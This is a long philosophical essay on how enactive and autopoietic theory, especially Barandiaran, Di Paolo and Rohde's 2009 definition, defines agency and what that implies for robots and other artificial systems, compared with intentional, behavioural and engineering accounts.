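# How enactive and autopoietic theory defines agency, and what the definitions say about artificial systems

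## Autopoiesis, autonomy and the enactive approach

Enactive theory is a school of thought in cognitive science and the philosophy of biology that explains mind and action through how living things maintain themselves. It grew out of the theory of autopoiesis, or self-production, which the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela developed around 1970. Both theories bear on what makes something an agent, a thing that acts rather than merely moves.

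In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) use several cases to raise the question of which systems act. These include a Khepera (a small wheeled robot used in laboratory experiments on behaviour) driving about an arena, a protocell (a very simple cell-like chemical system) pumping ions out through its membrane, and a bird gliding on the wind.

Everyday criteria for agency give conflicting answers in these cases. The robot covers the most ground under its own power, but because somebody built it to, and the protocell goes nowhere. If acting means spending one's own energy against the drift of the surroundings, the protocell easily qualifies, since it pushes ions against a chemical gradient. The bird barely qualifies, because the wind supplies nearly all the energy and the bird only tilts a wing now and then. Yet hardly anyone would deny that the bird is flying to where it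 wants to go. Barandiaran and colleagues define an agent, in short, as a self-sustaining organisation that regulates its interactions with its surroundings by its own norms. Nearly every term in that definition comes from older work on what a living system is.

### Autopoiesis

Maturana's medical students at the University of Chile kept asking him what began when life began and has stayed the same ever since. He could list features such as reproduction, heredity, growth and irritability, but he could not say when the list was complete unless he already knew what a living system was. So he and Varela looked instead for an organisation, meaning a set of relations among parts such that anything with those relations would behave as living things do. They published the result in Chile in 1972, and their *Autopoiesis and Cognition* (1980) brought it to English readers. Maturana coined the word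 "autopoiesis" from the Greek for "self" and "production", after a friend had talked to him about Don Quixote's choice between a life of action and a life of letters.

Maturana and Varela define an autopoietic system as a network of processes that produce components. Through their interactions, these components must keep regenerating the network that produced them. They must also make the system a distinct unit in space, with a boundary produced by its own operation. The living cell is the standard example. Nucleic acids help to specify proteins, and proteins, as enzymes, help to make more nucleic acids, more proteins and the lipids of the membrane. The membrane keeps all of this in one place so that production can continue. This pattern of production persists even as individual molecules are replaced.

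A car also runs by a chain of linked processes, but its pistons and tyres were made by other processes, in a factory. Maturana and Varela called such machines allopoietic, meaning that their operation produces something other than themselves. The factory is allopoietic too, since it produces cars and not factories. A crystal fails to be autopoietic for a different reason: it is defined by a fixed spatial arrangement, and no production goes on in it. An autocatalytic reaction comes closest to autopoiesis, because its products speed up their own production, but in a laboratory the reaction is bounded by a glass flask that it did not produce.

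Maturana and Varela concluded that an observer sets the boundaries of an allopoietic machine by choosing what counts as its input and output. An autopoietic system sets its own boundary, so its identity does not depend on how anyone describes it, a difference that matters a good deal for artificial systems. A brewer can usefully describe yeast as a device for turning sugar into alcohol, but that description leaves out what makes the yeast a unit.

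They went further and claimed that autopoiesis in physical space is necessary and sufficient for life, and that a system either has this organisation or lacks it. The definition doesn't require carbon or any other particular material. They called living things machines, meant it literally, and dismissed as nonsense the fear that life would lose its beauty if people could design it. An ordinary machine therefore fails their test because of what it produces, not because people built it or because it is made of metal.

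### Autonomy as operational closure

The definition fits a cell closely and other parts of biology less well. A nervous system does not produce a membrane around itself, and one nerve cell's activity does not chemically manufacture another's. Even so, these activities seem to depend on each other in a circular way. In *Principles of Biological Autonomy* (1979), Varela kept the requirement of circular dependence but dropped the requirement that it consist of molecules producing molecules, which let him apply the same analysis to the immune system and the nervous system. He called the general property operational closure. In an operationally closed network, every process depends on at least one other process in the network and enables at least one other. The enactive literature calls such a system autonomous.

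Three processes in a simple cell are enough to show the pattern:

> chemical reactions make membrane molecules → the molecules assemble into a membrane → the membrane keeps the reacting chemicals close together → the reactions go on making membrane molecules

Each process in the cell's loop depends on another process in the loop and enables another. Sugar entering the cell feeds the reactions, but its arrival does not depend on the loop, so it belongs to the environment. Heat loss depends on the loop but enables nothing in it, so it is also outside the system. The pattern of dependence therefore determines which processes belong to the system, without an observer first having to draw a boundary around the cell. The term "closure" is slightly misleading, because it refers only to this circle of dependence, while matter and energy pass through the system all the time.

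Such circles can form at more than one level. In *The Creative Circle*, Varela gives the example of lichen, in which algae and fungi, already living cells themselves, supply the conditions each other needs and so form a new unit. That unit disappears if the exchange is interrupted. *Making sense of sense making*, an enactivist essay, adds insect colonies as candidates and states that autonomy, not autopoiesis as such, connects life to cognition. Maturana continued to tie autopoiesis to chemistry, writing much later in *Metadesign* that living systems are closed networks of molecular production.

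The "enables" relation in Varela's generalisation is looser than "produces", which is fairly strict and which a chemist can check. Barandiaran and colleagues, who adopt Varela's notion, say they chose such terms for their generality. On their account, one process may enable another by supplying it with material or energy, by narrowing what it can do, or by being a condition of its stability. A relation this broad lets them look for autonomy among patterns of brain activity, loops of sensing and moving, or social habits, as well as among chemicals, but it also makes it harder to say with confidence that a given machine lacks autonomy.

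Autonomy in this sense has little to do with autonomy in engineering, where a robot is autonomous if it does its job without anyone steering it. Stapleton and Froese (2015), in *Is Collective Agency a Coherent Idea?*, argue that such a robot can still be defined entirely from outside, since the observer's interests determine what counts as the robot, its designers set its task, and an outsider judges whether it has succeeded. Conversely, a bacterium in a laboratory flask is autonomous in the enactive sense as long as it keeps making itself, even though a technician constantly supervises it and measures out its food.

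### Precariousness, coupling and sense-making

Later enactive writers add a further condition, precariousness, which means that each process in a network would run down or stop without the network. This rules out networks whose processes enable one another but could each continue if the network broke up. Evan Thompson, a philosopher who worked with Varela, reports in his blog essay *The Enactive Approach* that he and Ezequiel Di Paolo include the condition in their definition of an autonomous system, which must be both operationally closed and precarious. Bich and Arnellos, in *Autopoiesis, Autonomy and Organizational Biology*, argue that autopoiesis always included this kind of instability. That seems right for the cell, where unrepaired membranes decay. It is less obvious for autonomy in general, which is presumably why Thompson and Di Paolo state the condition separately.

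The philosopher Hans Jonas observed that a stone persists without doing anything, but an organism must continually maintain itself by metabolism and ceases to exist if it stops. Of metabolism he wrote in 1968 that "'To be' is its intrinsic goal", a passage that Barandiaran and colleagues quote and build on. The Khepera robot would be much the same after a year in a cupboard, apart from a flat battery, whereas a protocell starts to disintegrate when its chemistry stops. Some processes therefore have to happen for the protocell to persist, and they can fail to happen, whether or not anyone is watching. Barandiaran and colleagues accordingly read "autonomy" by its Greek roots, to mean that a self (*autos*) and its norms (*nomos*) arise from the same organisation.

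An organism that must keep rebuilding itself needs sugar, light or some other supply, so it has to interact with its surroundings. This continuing mutual influence is called coupling. On Maturana and Varela's account, the surroundings can trigger a change in the system, but the system's structure determines what that change is. Over many such encounters, the system and its surroundings come to fit each other, provided the system's organisation survives. Maturana adds that this kind of fit also occurs outside life, wherever something pliable goes through repeated encounters without losing its organisation. A shoe and the foot that wears it are an example. Coupling alone therefore does not distinguish a gliding bird from a leaf on the same wind.

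On this view, the bird differs from the leaf in having a stake in how the encounter goes. Varela (1997), in *Patterns of Life*, gives the example of a bacterium swimming up a gradient of sucrose. A physicist can describe the scene in terms of membrane permeability, the viscosity of the fluid and the mechanics of the beating flagellum, without mentioning food. Sucrose is food only in relation to a bacterium whose metabolism uses it to keep going. Without the bacterium, the chemistry would still be there, but nothing in it would be good or bad for anybody. Varela therefore separates the *environment*, which is the surroundings as an observer describes them, from the organism's *world*, which is the same surroundings as they matter to its continued existence. This world still depends on physical facts, such as that sucrose forms gradients and can cross a membrane, so the bacterium does not invent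 it.

Enactive writers call this relation sense-making: an organism relates to its surroundings as good or bad for its own continuation. In Barandiaran and colleagues' version, what would otherwise be a mere event takes on a value because the system acts to make up for a deviation that threatens it. (Whether it can detect the trend before the danger is acute is a further matter, which the literature treats under the name of adaptivity.)

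Varela says that the identity he ascribes to organisms has no psychological meaning, so "sense" here need not imply that a bacterium has thoughts. On a modest reading, the claim is that a sugar gradient affects whether a bacterium continues to exist as a bacterium, and that the bacterium's own activity depends on that difference. Neither is true of a glass bead in the same dish. This much is hard to dispute, though a sceptic may question whether it should be called "sense" or meaning.

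### The enactive approach, and a quarrel about goals

Maturana's earlier work on colour vision set a precedent for the step from cells to minds. In the 1960s he and his colleagues tried and failed to match the activity of cells in the pigeon's retina to the colours in front of the bird; many physically different scenes give rise to the same colour experience. They made progress when they instead related retinal activity to the experience of colour, and treated the outside world as triggering activity whose form the nervous system determines. Maturana concluded that perception is not the grasping of a ready-made reality.

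Varela, Thompson and the psychologist Eleanor Rosch turned such ideas into a programme for cognitive science in *The Embodied Mind* (1991). Most cognitive science at the time took a mind to be a device that receives inputs, forms internal representations of an independent world and computes outputs. The book proposed instead to understand cognitive systems by their operational closure. In its account, such a system *enacts* a world, a domain of distinctions inseparable from the system's own structure, rather than representing an independent one, which is why the approach is called "enactive". The label now also covers other theories, including one about the role of movement in perception and a "radical" enactivism that does without mental content in basic cognition. The definitions of agency come from the branch that descends from Maturana and Varela. Stapleton and Froese prefer to call this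 branch biological enactivism, because not everyone in it accepts that autopoiesis is necessary or sufficient for cognition.

Maturana's successors disagreed with him about purpose. He held that purpose, function and goal are "unnecessary and misleading" in an account of living systems, and in their 1972 text he and Varela call living systems "purposeless". They argue that a machine's organisation consists of relations among components and rules for how they change, so each state determines the next. An observer who sees both states may call the later one the aim of the earlier, but that aim belongs to the observer's description and plays no part in producing the later state. Maturana said the same of "control" and even of "regulation".

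Barandiaran and colleagues' 2009 definition of agency, however, depends on the terms "regulation" and "norms", and they follow Jonas in speaking openly of goals. Varela's 1997 position was somewhere in between. He wrote that a cell acts on what is missing "so that" its identity may continue, but immediately added that he implied no teleology.

Maturana and Jonas largely agree on the facts. Maturana accepted that a living system disintegrates once it loses its autopoietic organisation, and Jonas's argument starts from that fact alone. They disagree about whether it follows that the system ought to do what keeps it from falling apart. Jonas and the later enactivists think it does, for any being whose existence depends on its own activity. Maturana thinks an observer adds the "ought" to a description of what happens.

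## From tests of consciousness and will to definitions by organisation

Maturana and Jonas both started from living things in general. Philosophers of action have mostly started from people, and have asked what separates what a person does from what merely happens to her. Engineers needed a word for robots and programs that work unsupervised, and settled for a looser definition of agency. The case for the enactive definitions rests largely on the limits of these two older approaches.

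### Acting for a reason

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* traces the usual philosophical account of agency to work by Elizabeth Anscombe (1957) and Donald Davidson (1963). On their view, something is an action because somebody did it intentionally. For example, you come home and turn on the light, which alerts a burglar you didn't know was there. Anscombe and Davidson treat turning on the light and alerting the burglar as one event with two descriptions. You intended it only under the first, but that is enough to make alerting the burglar your action too. If you had alerted him by sneezing, that would not be your action, because you didn't intend the sneeze under any description.

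Both philosophers held that to act intentionally is to act for a reason. Such a reason combines a goal with a belief about how to reach it. For example, you flip a switch because you want to see and think the switch will help. Davidson added that the desire and the belief must cause the movement in the right way. This causal account became the standard theory of action. Some philosophers accept the link between action and intention but deny that reasons are causes. Many others now think that an intention cannot be reduced to a desire plus a belief, because of its role in long-term planning.

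The phrase "in the right way" raises a problem, which Davidson himself illustrated with a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and sees that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his hands slacken and the man falls. His desire and belief gave him a reason to loosen his grip and also caused it to loosen, yet he did not *do* anything. Davidson doubted that anyone could spell out the right kind of causing, and the theory has faced this problem ever since.

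Some critics of the causal theory object that if an action is only one set of events causing another, nobody is left to do the acting. Alfred Mele, who defends the theory, replies that a human agent is simply a human being who acts. That is a sensible answer for human beings, because we already know which thing the human being is. It doesn't help with a robot or a protocell, where we would first have to find out whether there is an agent at all.

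The standard theory also makes it hard for anything that isn't human to count as an agent. Tomczyk (2024), in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, explains why Davidson thought that only people qualify. In Davidson's view, to believe something, a creature must be able to take it as true or false, which requires the concepts of truth and falsity, and only language users have those. Other defenders of the theory credit animals with beliefs and desires wherever this best explains what the animals do, but even they would struggle to attribute beliefs to a bacterium.

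### Conscious will

Requiring *conscious* intention goes further than Davidson did. He described a cook who, without thinking about it, adds spice to a stew to improve the taste. Davidson counted this as intentional because the cook would have reasoned from his desire for a better taste and his belief that spice would improve it, if he had been aware of them. Volitionism, a different tradition, holds that every bodily action begins with an act of will that nothing causes. Its critics object that this assumes what has to be explained, which is how an agent controls what she does.

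Most people assume that their conscious intentions make a difference to how they act. The best-known challenge came from the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet in 1985. Libet asked people to make a simple, prearranged movement whenever they felt the urge, and recorded their readiness potential, a change in the brain's electrical activity already known to precede intentional movements. The potential began about 350 milliseconds before the conscious wish to move. Libet concluded that people do not consciously initiate their movements, and lack free will as they usually think of it.

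Most philosophers who have written about the experiment reject that conclusion, even when they accept the measurements. The conscious intention may arrive late and still help to cause the movement. The task is also odd, because the participants have no reason to move at one moment rather than another. In 2012 Schurger and colleagues tested a model in which the timing of such movements depends on when random fluctuations in neural activity cross a threshold. If the model is right, we can learn little from Libet's result about everyday decisions, which people usually make for reasons.

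The psychologist Daniel Wegner made a related argument from cases in which people's feeling of control does not match the control they have. He inferred that conscious intentions are previews of our actions and do not cause them. The cases show that the feeling can mislead, but it hardly follows that intentions never cause actions.

These experiments raise a problem for using conscious initiation as a test of agency, but they do not show that people fail to be agents. If Libet was right, the test implies that his participants did not act when they moved. If his critics are right, the test may work for deliberate choices, but it still gives the wrong answer for the cook and for a driver who changes gear in the middle of a conversation. Consciousness may well matter a great deal to human action, and few philosophers would accept that everything we do might be like seasoning the stew. But there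 is no agreed account of how often consciousness must be present, or in what form.

### Judging by behaviour

A computer passes Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game if it can trick a person, through a language interface, into taking it for another person. No one needs to look inside the machine. Turing was asking about thinking, but the same approach would work for agency, and anything that behaved convincingly enough like an agent would count as one.

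One worry is that people are easily convinced that something has a mind. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel found that viewers readily explain the movements of animated objects by what the objects want and believe. Datteri (2026), in *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots*, gives the example of someone saying that a robotic vacuum cleaner wants to go to the kitchen.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett turned this habit into a theory. Taking what he called the intentional stance towards a thing means assuming that it has beliefs and desires, and predicting that it will act rationally on them. Someone playing against a chess program, for example, does well to assume that it wants to keep its queen. In a passage quoted in Stephen Stich's *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), Dennett writes that some computers "undeniably are intentional systems", because the stance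 is the most efficient way to predict them. He treats it as a separate question whether they could also be conscious, or have thoughts and desires.

Dennett's intentional stance does not fit every system, because its predictions can fail. Suppose a magnet under a dish drags a bead along the same path that a bacterium takes towards some sugar. An observer might say that both are seeking the sugar. If we move the sugar, the bacterium changes course but the bead does not, so the stance no longer predicts the bead's movement. Slors (2015) notes in *Two Improvements to the Intentional Stance Theory* that Dennett's theory ties intentional states to real patterns in behaviour. Slors thinks this is not enough for a naturalistic account of mental content, which should rest on a more basic kind of directedness that exists whether or not anybody ascribes it.

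Machines that pass every such trial are harder cases for Dennett. A well-made robot will follow the sugar wherever we put it. On the intentional stance, it is then as much an agent as the bacterium, and Dennett thinks it pointless to ask whether its autonomy is authentic. Most defenders of the standard theory disagree, and want to know whether the robot has internal states with the right content. Enactive writers also want to look inside the robot, but for something other than states with the right content.

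### The engineers' definitions

Definitions of "agent" multiplied in the 1990s, as robotics and software researchers adopted the word. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook defined an agent as "anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors" and acting on it through effectors. Pattie Maes, at MIT, defined it as a system that "tries to fulfill a set of goals" in a complex and changing environment. Randall Beer defined it as an embodied system that pursues "internal or external goals by its own actions" while interacting with its surroundings over a long period. Tim Smithers required that an agent be able to "initiate, sustain, and maintain" such an interaction as an essential part of its normal functioning.

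Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, reviewed about a dozen such proposals and tested many of them on a payroll program. They point out that Russell and Norvig's wording makes every program an agent if receiving input counts as sensing and producing output counts as acting. They were also unsure whether Maes's definition excluded the payroll program. They define an agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time "in pursuit of its own agenda", and so affects what it will sense later. The payroll program fails this definition because its output does not normally change its later input, and because it runs once and then stops until somebody calls it again. An ordinary spell checker fails for the same reasons, but one that corrects text as a person types might pass.

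A thermostat meets Franklin and Graesser's definition. It senses the temperature and switches the heating, which changes the temperature it senses next, and this continues over time. Franklin and Graesser anticipated this result and accepted it, remarking, "Strange things sometimes happen at the extremes." The thermostat also meets Russell and Norvig's definition. It seems to meet Beer's, since he allows external goals and the householder has supplied one. Whether it meets Smithers's depends on whether it "initiates" anything when the room gets cold. Maes's definition might exclude it, but only if we decide that a living room is not a complex environment or that a thermostat does not try to fulfil goals.

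Russell and Norvig described the notion of an agent as "a tool for analyzing systems" and never meant it to divide the world into agents and everything else. Someone designing a heating controller may well find it useful to list what the device senses and what it can change. Franklin and Graesser expected their broad class to be too large for most purposes, and proposed narrowing it with further properties such as learning, mobility or communication. These definitions are reasonable for engineering, but we can't use them to determine whether a thermostat and a bacterium have anything important in common.

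### The case for looking at organisation

Barandiaran and colleagues object that most of these definitions are incomplete because they define "agent" in terms of "action", "goal" or "perception", but rely on intuition for the meaning of those words. If we do not know whether the thermostat is an agent, we do not know whether its switching is an action, since an action is roughly what an agent does. Franklin and Graesser's phrase "its own agenda" is also loose. They expressly allow that another agent designed the goals in, so "own" means little more than that the goals are now in the machine.

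Plans to create an agent by adding a mental property such as consciousness have a similar gap. They assume a candidate agent without specifying what makes it an agent. Engineers who want to "make it conscious" would first have to decide what "it" refers to, which could mean the processor, the program, the robot's body, or the robot together with the computers that train it. Even if they knew how to produce consciousness, they would not know from that alone where one agent stops and its surroundings begin.

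Barandiaran and colleagues therefore propose what they call a generative definition. A descriptive definition only lists the features we associate with agency, whereas a generative one describes a kind of organisation that would itself produce them. They concede that a list of criteria would be enough to sort many cases. But it would not explain why the features occur together, or specify what someone would need to build to make an agent. Maturana had run into the same problem when he tried to define life by a list of features.

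The enactive definition still relies on undefined terms such as "regulate" and "norm", which Maturana would not have allowed. Every definition must leave some terms undefined, but the claimed advantage of this one is that more of its terms lead to things a scientist can investigate without first deciding what is an agent, such as whether a membrane would decay if the reactions inside it stopped. That seems to me a real advantage for a cell, and a smaller one where the relevant processes are habits or patterns of brain activity.

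Rohde and Stewart (2008), in *Ascriptional and 'genuine' autonomy*, make a parallel argument about autonomy. Because human judgement is fallible, they distinguish ascribing autonomy to a thing from its actually being autonomous. They hold, against both Turing's test and Dennett's stance, that we can get beyond first impressions by developing a serious hypothesis about the mechanism that generates the behaviour. To show how a mechanism can help make a disputed idea credible, they cite a computer model of the Baldwin effect, the proposal that what animals learn during their lives can steer the evolution of their species. Biologists had suspected the idea of tacitly relying on the inheritance of acquired traits, until Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan's 1987 simulation removed that suspicion by showing how the effect could work without it.

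Yet Rohde and Stewart do not think there can be a strict line between ascribed and genuine autonomy. They borrow a story from Maturana and Varela about a pilot who has spent his whole life inside a submarine. Someone on the shore admires how he avoids the reef, but the pilot knows only meters and levers and has no idea what a reef is. The story illustrates that every description, including a scientist's description of a mechanism, is made from some observer's point of view. Rohde and Stewart therefore settle for "fortified ascription", a judgement strengthened by knowledge of the mechanism. This is a weaker claim than "genuine" suggests, but it still gives people who disagree about a robot its mechanism to examine, as well as their impressions of it.

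### A rival more than a replacement

Within enactive theory, definitions by organisation have replaced the older tests. In artificial life, the field that studies lifelike processes by building them, only some researchers accept these definitions. Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo (2007) reported in *Autonomy* that the field had no agreed definition of autonomy.

Elsewhere the older standards are still in use. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, observes that philosophers still tend to take human intentional action as their model, and that this makes it hard for them to give a positive account of anything simpler. Researchers who want a broader notion do not necessarily turn to enactivism. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, describe agency as a profile of seven capacities, each a matter of degree: representing the environment, having goals, forming expectations, deciding, planning,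 learning from feedback, and doing all this without outside control. They see little reason to deny limited agency to a robotic vacuum cleaner or to a sponge larva, which swims towards light and looks for a place to settle. An enactivist would distinguish the two because only the larva has to keep itself in existence.

Defenders of the intentional standard can also reply that minimal agency is a different subject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this reply, on which the standard theory explains *intentional* agency and is compatible with more basic kinds that involve no mental representation. Bacteria may then have a basic kind of agency without requiring any change to Davidson's account of people.

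This settles much of the disagreement, but anyone who accepts bacterial agency has to give up Anscombe and Davidson's starting point, that action as such derives from intentional action, or restrict it to creatures with intentions. Some enactivists reject this settlement. They argue that much of what people do, such as driving or improvising jazz, is a skilled response to the situation that needs no inner representation, and the most radical extend this to all human action. Their opponents answer that a jazz player's responses usually serve longer-term plans, such as playing the concert she agreed to months ago. It is hard to see how to explain those plans without representations of the future. Barandiaran and colleagues hope to work upwards from the simplest behaviour to such cases, but nobody has done so yet, and the claim that bacterial and human agency are one subject remains a research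 programme.

Deciding whether a system is a minimal agent also does not settle whether it experiences anything. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, argue that basic agency does not require consciousness, since bacteria pursue nutrients without awareness. Consciousness does not guarantee action either. Davidson's climber, for example, is fully conscious when his grip fails, but he does not act. Chai and Railton also separate agency from consciousness, and see little reason at present to think existing AI agents have experiences, however highly they rate on the seven capacities.

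Responsibility is a further question. A bear that steals food from a campsite acts, and is presumably conscious, but it would be unreasonable to blame it. On the standard view of moral agency, which Formosa and colleagues take from Kenneth Himma, an agent can be blamed only if it can deliberate rationally and recognise moral requirements, and both abilities depend on consciousness. Formosa and colleagues doubt that consciousness is necessary, and leave room for a future machine that could meet moral requirements in a limited way without it. Since they also hold that only conscious beings can be wronged, such a machine would have duties to others without being owed any.

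## The 2009 definition and its three conditions

Barandiaran and colleagues start by describing an agent, in terms they hope nobody will dispute, as a system "doing something by itself according to certain goals or norms" in some environment. They reached this wording by removing the details from the engineers' definitions, and they draw one condition from each part of it. Individuality requires the *system* to be distinct from its surroundings. Interactional asymmetry requires a system acting *by itself* to shape its interactions with its surroundings more than the surroundings do. Normativity requires a system acting *according to goals or norms* to be able to succeed or fail by a standard of its own.

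Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde hold that an agent must meet all three conditions, and that anything that meets all three is an agent. Their argument for the second claim is that they find it very difficult to think of a counterexample, which is modest support. They present the definition as a proposal that later models and experiments may force them to revise.

### Individuality and the regress argument

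An observer can draw a boundary around almost anything. We can call a table, a pen, some paper, a computer and a lamp a "workplace", though only our use for them binds them together. Physical forces hold an atomic nucleus together and mechanical links hold a clock together, but what belongs to the clock *as a clock* still depends on somebody's wish to tell the time. Similarly, Barandiaran and colleagues think we usually call a robot one thing because its parts are joined and move as a unit, and because the whole performs to a standard its designer finds useful.

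Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that an agent must define its own identity as an individual, and in doing so define an environment in which it acts. If every agent needed an observer to distinguish it from its surroundings, the observer, also an agent, would need another observer, and so on in an infinite regress. They take the contrast between assigned and self-defined identity from Jonas, who wrote that people accord an artefact its identity, whereas a living thing's identity is "owned by, not loaned to its subject". *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) restates the regress as the reason for the individuality condition.

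The regress shows that some individuals must mark themselves off, but not quite that every agent must. The chain could stop at human beings, who define themselves and could then draw the boundary around the robot. Ruling this out requires a further premise, that a boundary drawn by someone else is not enough for agency. There is a fair case for that premise, because if the robot's boundary moves whenever our interests change, so does the answer to whether the robot did something or something happened to it. But applying the argument to machines depends heavily on this premise, and the regress alone does not establish it.

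An agent can define itself without being self-sufficient. Barandiaran and colleagues accept that it may depend on other agents to evolve and develop, and on its environment to survive. But they think it has to keep defining itself for as long as it exists, partly through what it does.

### Interactional asymmetry

Every living thing exchanges matter and energy with its surroundings, but so does a puddle, so exchange alone isn't enough for us to say that one side is acting. *Agency in the Age of AI* (2025) describes the additional requirement as the ability to initiate actions, which is roughly what most people would say. Barandiaran and colleagues tried to make this idea precise in terms of causes, and found that the two obvious ways of doing so fail.

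One approach, taken by Stuart Kauffman and later by Ruiz-Mirazo and Moreno, looks for the source of action in how a cell channels energy. A cell couples reactions that release energy to reactions that need it, and so does work that takes it away from where physics alone would have led. By this measure, a cell acts when it pumps ions out or swims, but not when it drifts with the current or bursts because water floods in. A gliding bird is a problem for this approach, because the wind does nearly all the work while a slight movement of the wing determines where the bird ends up. We would like to say that the wing movement caused the flight to the target, but then "cause" no longer means "provided the energy".

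The other approach is statistical. We could record changes inside and outside the system, and measure how well earlier changes on one side predict later changes on the other. If changes inside reliably come first, the system is the source. These methods often assume that the statistics of the data stay constant over time and that the interaction is close to linear, which is seldom true of organisms. Barandiaran and colleagues also have a simpler objection. Diving off a cliff into the sea is an action and falling off it is not, but apart from a split second at the edge, gravity and air resistance govern both bodies in the same way. Without a large sample of nearly identical dives and falls, the statistics would probably not distinguish them.

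Their solution is to ask for less than causation. The agent need not power the interaction or dominate it from moment to moment. It has to *modulate* it, which means changing the conditions under which the interaction takes place. They write this as two coupled equations and a third:

```
(1)  dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)
(2)  dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)
(3)  Δp    = H_T(S),    where p is a subset of Q
```

*S* is the state of the agent and *E* is the state of the environment. The first two equations give the rates at which these states change, using the functions *F* and *G*. Both functions contain both *S* and *E*, so the agent and environment influence each other and neither is privileged. *Q* stands for all the conditions and constraints that shape this mutual influence, including constraints inside the agent and the environment. The agent can affect some of these conditions, and *p* describes those at a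 given time. Equation 3 gives the change in them, Δ*p*, as a function *H* of the agent's state. The relation is asymmetrical because the environment has no matching equation. The subscript *T* marks the interval during which equation 3 holds, since the agent doesn't modulate the coupling all the time.

Before the jump, the diver's body and the solid ground push against each other, as equations 1 and 2 describe. A sequence of muscle movements, which is a change in *S*, then takes the diver over the edge. This changes *p* drastically, and free fall governs the interaction from then on. Equations 1 and 2 describe much the same descent for the person who slips, but that person's own modulation did not cause the change at the edge. The same muscle movements ten metres inland would have produced only a hop, so whether a movement amounts to a dive also depends on the rest of *Q*. Similarly, the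 bird tilts a wing to change how the wind acts on it, and the wind then moves the bird.

The requirement is deliberately weak. An agent has to alter the coupling systematically and repeatedly, but other things can alter it too, and the environment may sometimes change *p* by accident. At the extreme, an agent may only be able to break a coupling off. The condition therefore excludes little by itself. A thermostat seems to meet it, since a change inside the device switches the heating on for a while and so changes how the room and the device affect each other. If thermostats are not agents, they must fail the individuality or normativity condition.

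In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (2025), Barandiaran renames the condition "causal asymmetry". This is slightly odd, because he and his colleagues had chosen modulation to avoid the difficulties with causes.

### Normativity

Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that an action needs a norm, a reference condition that it can meet or fail to meet. For example, a person with Parkinson's disease is an individual, and the tremor in her hand comes from her own body, but nobody would say that she is shaking her hand the way she might shake a bottle of medicine. Barandiaran and colleagues use *regulation* for cases where a system alters its coupling to satisfy a norm, and *modulation* for the alteration alone. They use "norm" and "goal" interchangeably because, in the simplest cases, both refer to a condition that a process has to achieve.

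No such condition follows from the laws of physics alone, because nothing can fail to obey them. *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran and Egbert, 2013) compares a bacterium, which can fail to move up a sugar gradient, with a planet, which cannot fail to follow its orbit. Artefacts can fail, but by standards that people apply to them. The same object may be broken for one purpose and work perfectly well for another, and nothing about the object itself determines which purpose counts. An agent's norm must come from the system's own organisation. The agent may meet it to a greater or lesser degree, and it need not concern survival directly.

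Human norms are hard to fit into this definition. In *Situated Agency*, McGann gives the example of a tailor cutting cloth. Whether she cuts it well depends on the fabric, the customs of her trade and next season's fashions, none of which is inside her. McGann concludes that norms belong to whole situations. Barandiaran and colleagues had allowed for social norms, arguing that it is always the individual who takes them on, acts by them and bears the effects of failing. Their argument identifies who succeeds or fails, but McGann's main point stands because the standard itself comes largely from outside the individual. "A norm of the system's own" therefore has to mean something looser for the tailor than for a cell.

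Heras-Escribano, Noble and de Pinedo object from the opposite direction. Drawing on Wittgenstein, they find it "deeply paradoxical" to attribute norms to anything that has no social life, and they suggest that dispositions often explain living processes better. On their view, we can say that a bacterium tends to swim towards sugar without attributing a norm to it. Maturana and Jonas also disagreed about where the "ought" comes from.

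### Five test cases

Barandiaran and colleagues check the conditions against five cases, four of which fail for different reasons.

| Interaction | Individuality | Interactional asymmetry | Normativity | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gas in a container | No: the container limits it from outside | No | No | No |
| A cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes: it produces and maintains itself, including its membrane | No: its organisation does not bring the osmosis about | Yes, if the osmosis benefits the cell, for example by balancing its sugar concentration | No |
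| A person with Parkinson's tremor | Yes: the body produces and maintains its organisation | Yes: the movements originate in the body | No: the movements answer to no norm that the body generates | No |
| A kitten whose mother warms it | Yes: it produces and repairs itself | No: the mother drives the interaction | Yes: the warmth keeps the kitten's temperature within viable limits | No |
| A bacterium swimming by chemotaxis that depends on its metabolism | Yes: it produces and maintains itself, including its membrane | Yes: the movements originate in the bacterium | Yes: it regulates the interaction internally, in direct connection with its self-maintenance | Yes |

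Chemotaxis is movement guided by chemicals in the surroundings. Each row describes one interaction, so the kitten could still be an agent in others despite the "no" in the last column. If it crawled towards its mother because it was cold, the answer would presumably change. The kitten and the tremor show why asymmetry and normativity must be separate conditions. What happens to the kitten is good for it by its own standard, but somebody else is doing it, so asymmetry is missing. The same is true of a patient on an operating table. The tremor lacks normativity, because it comes from the person but serves no norm of hers.

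The asymmetry column is less satisfactory. The 2009 paper justifies the "yes" for the tremor and the bacterium by describing each as the "energetic and dynamic source" of its movements. These two criteria are close to the measures that the examples of the gliding bird and the diver had just shown to be unreliable. The paper also holds that an agent acts as a whole and that no isolated mechanism inside it drives it, yet a tremor looks very much like the product of such a mechanism. The tremor arguably fails on asymmetry too, which would leave the table with no clear example of asymmetry without normativity.

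### The definition, clause by clause

The generative definition describes an organisation from which the three conditions follow. Its short form defines an agent as an autonomous organisation that adaptively regulates its coupling with its environment according to norms that its own viability conditions establish. The longer form explains these terms. A bacterium swimming up a sugar gradient, which *Transforming Agency* (2024) describes as a widely accepted paradigm of agency, illustrates what each term requires.

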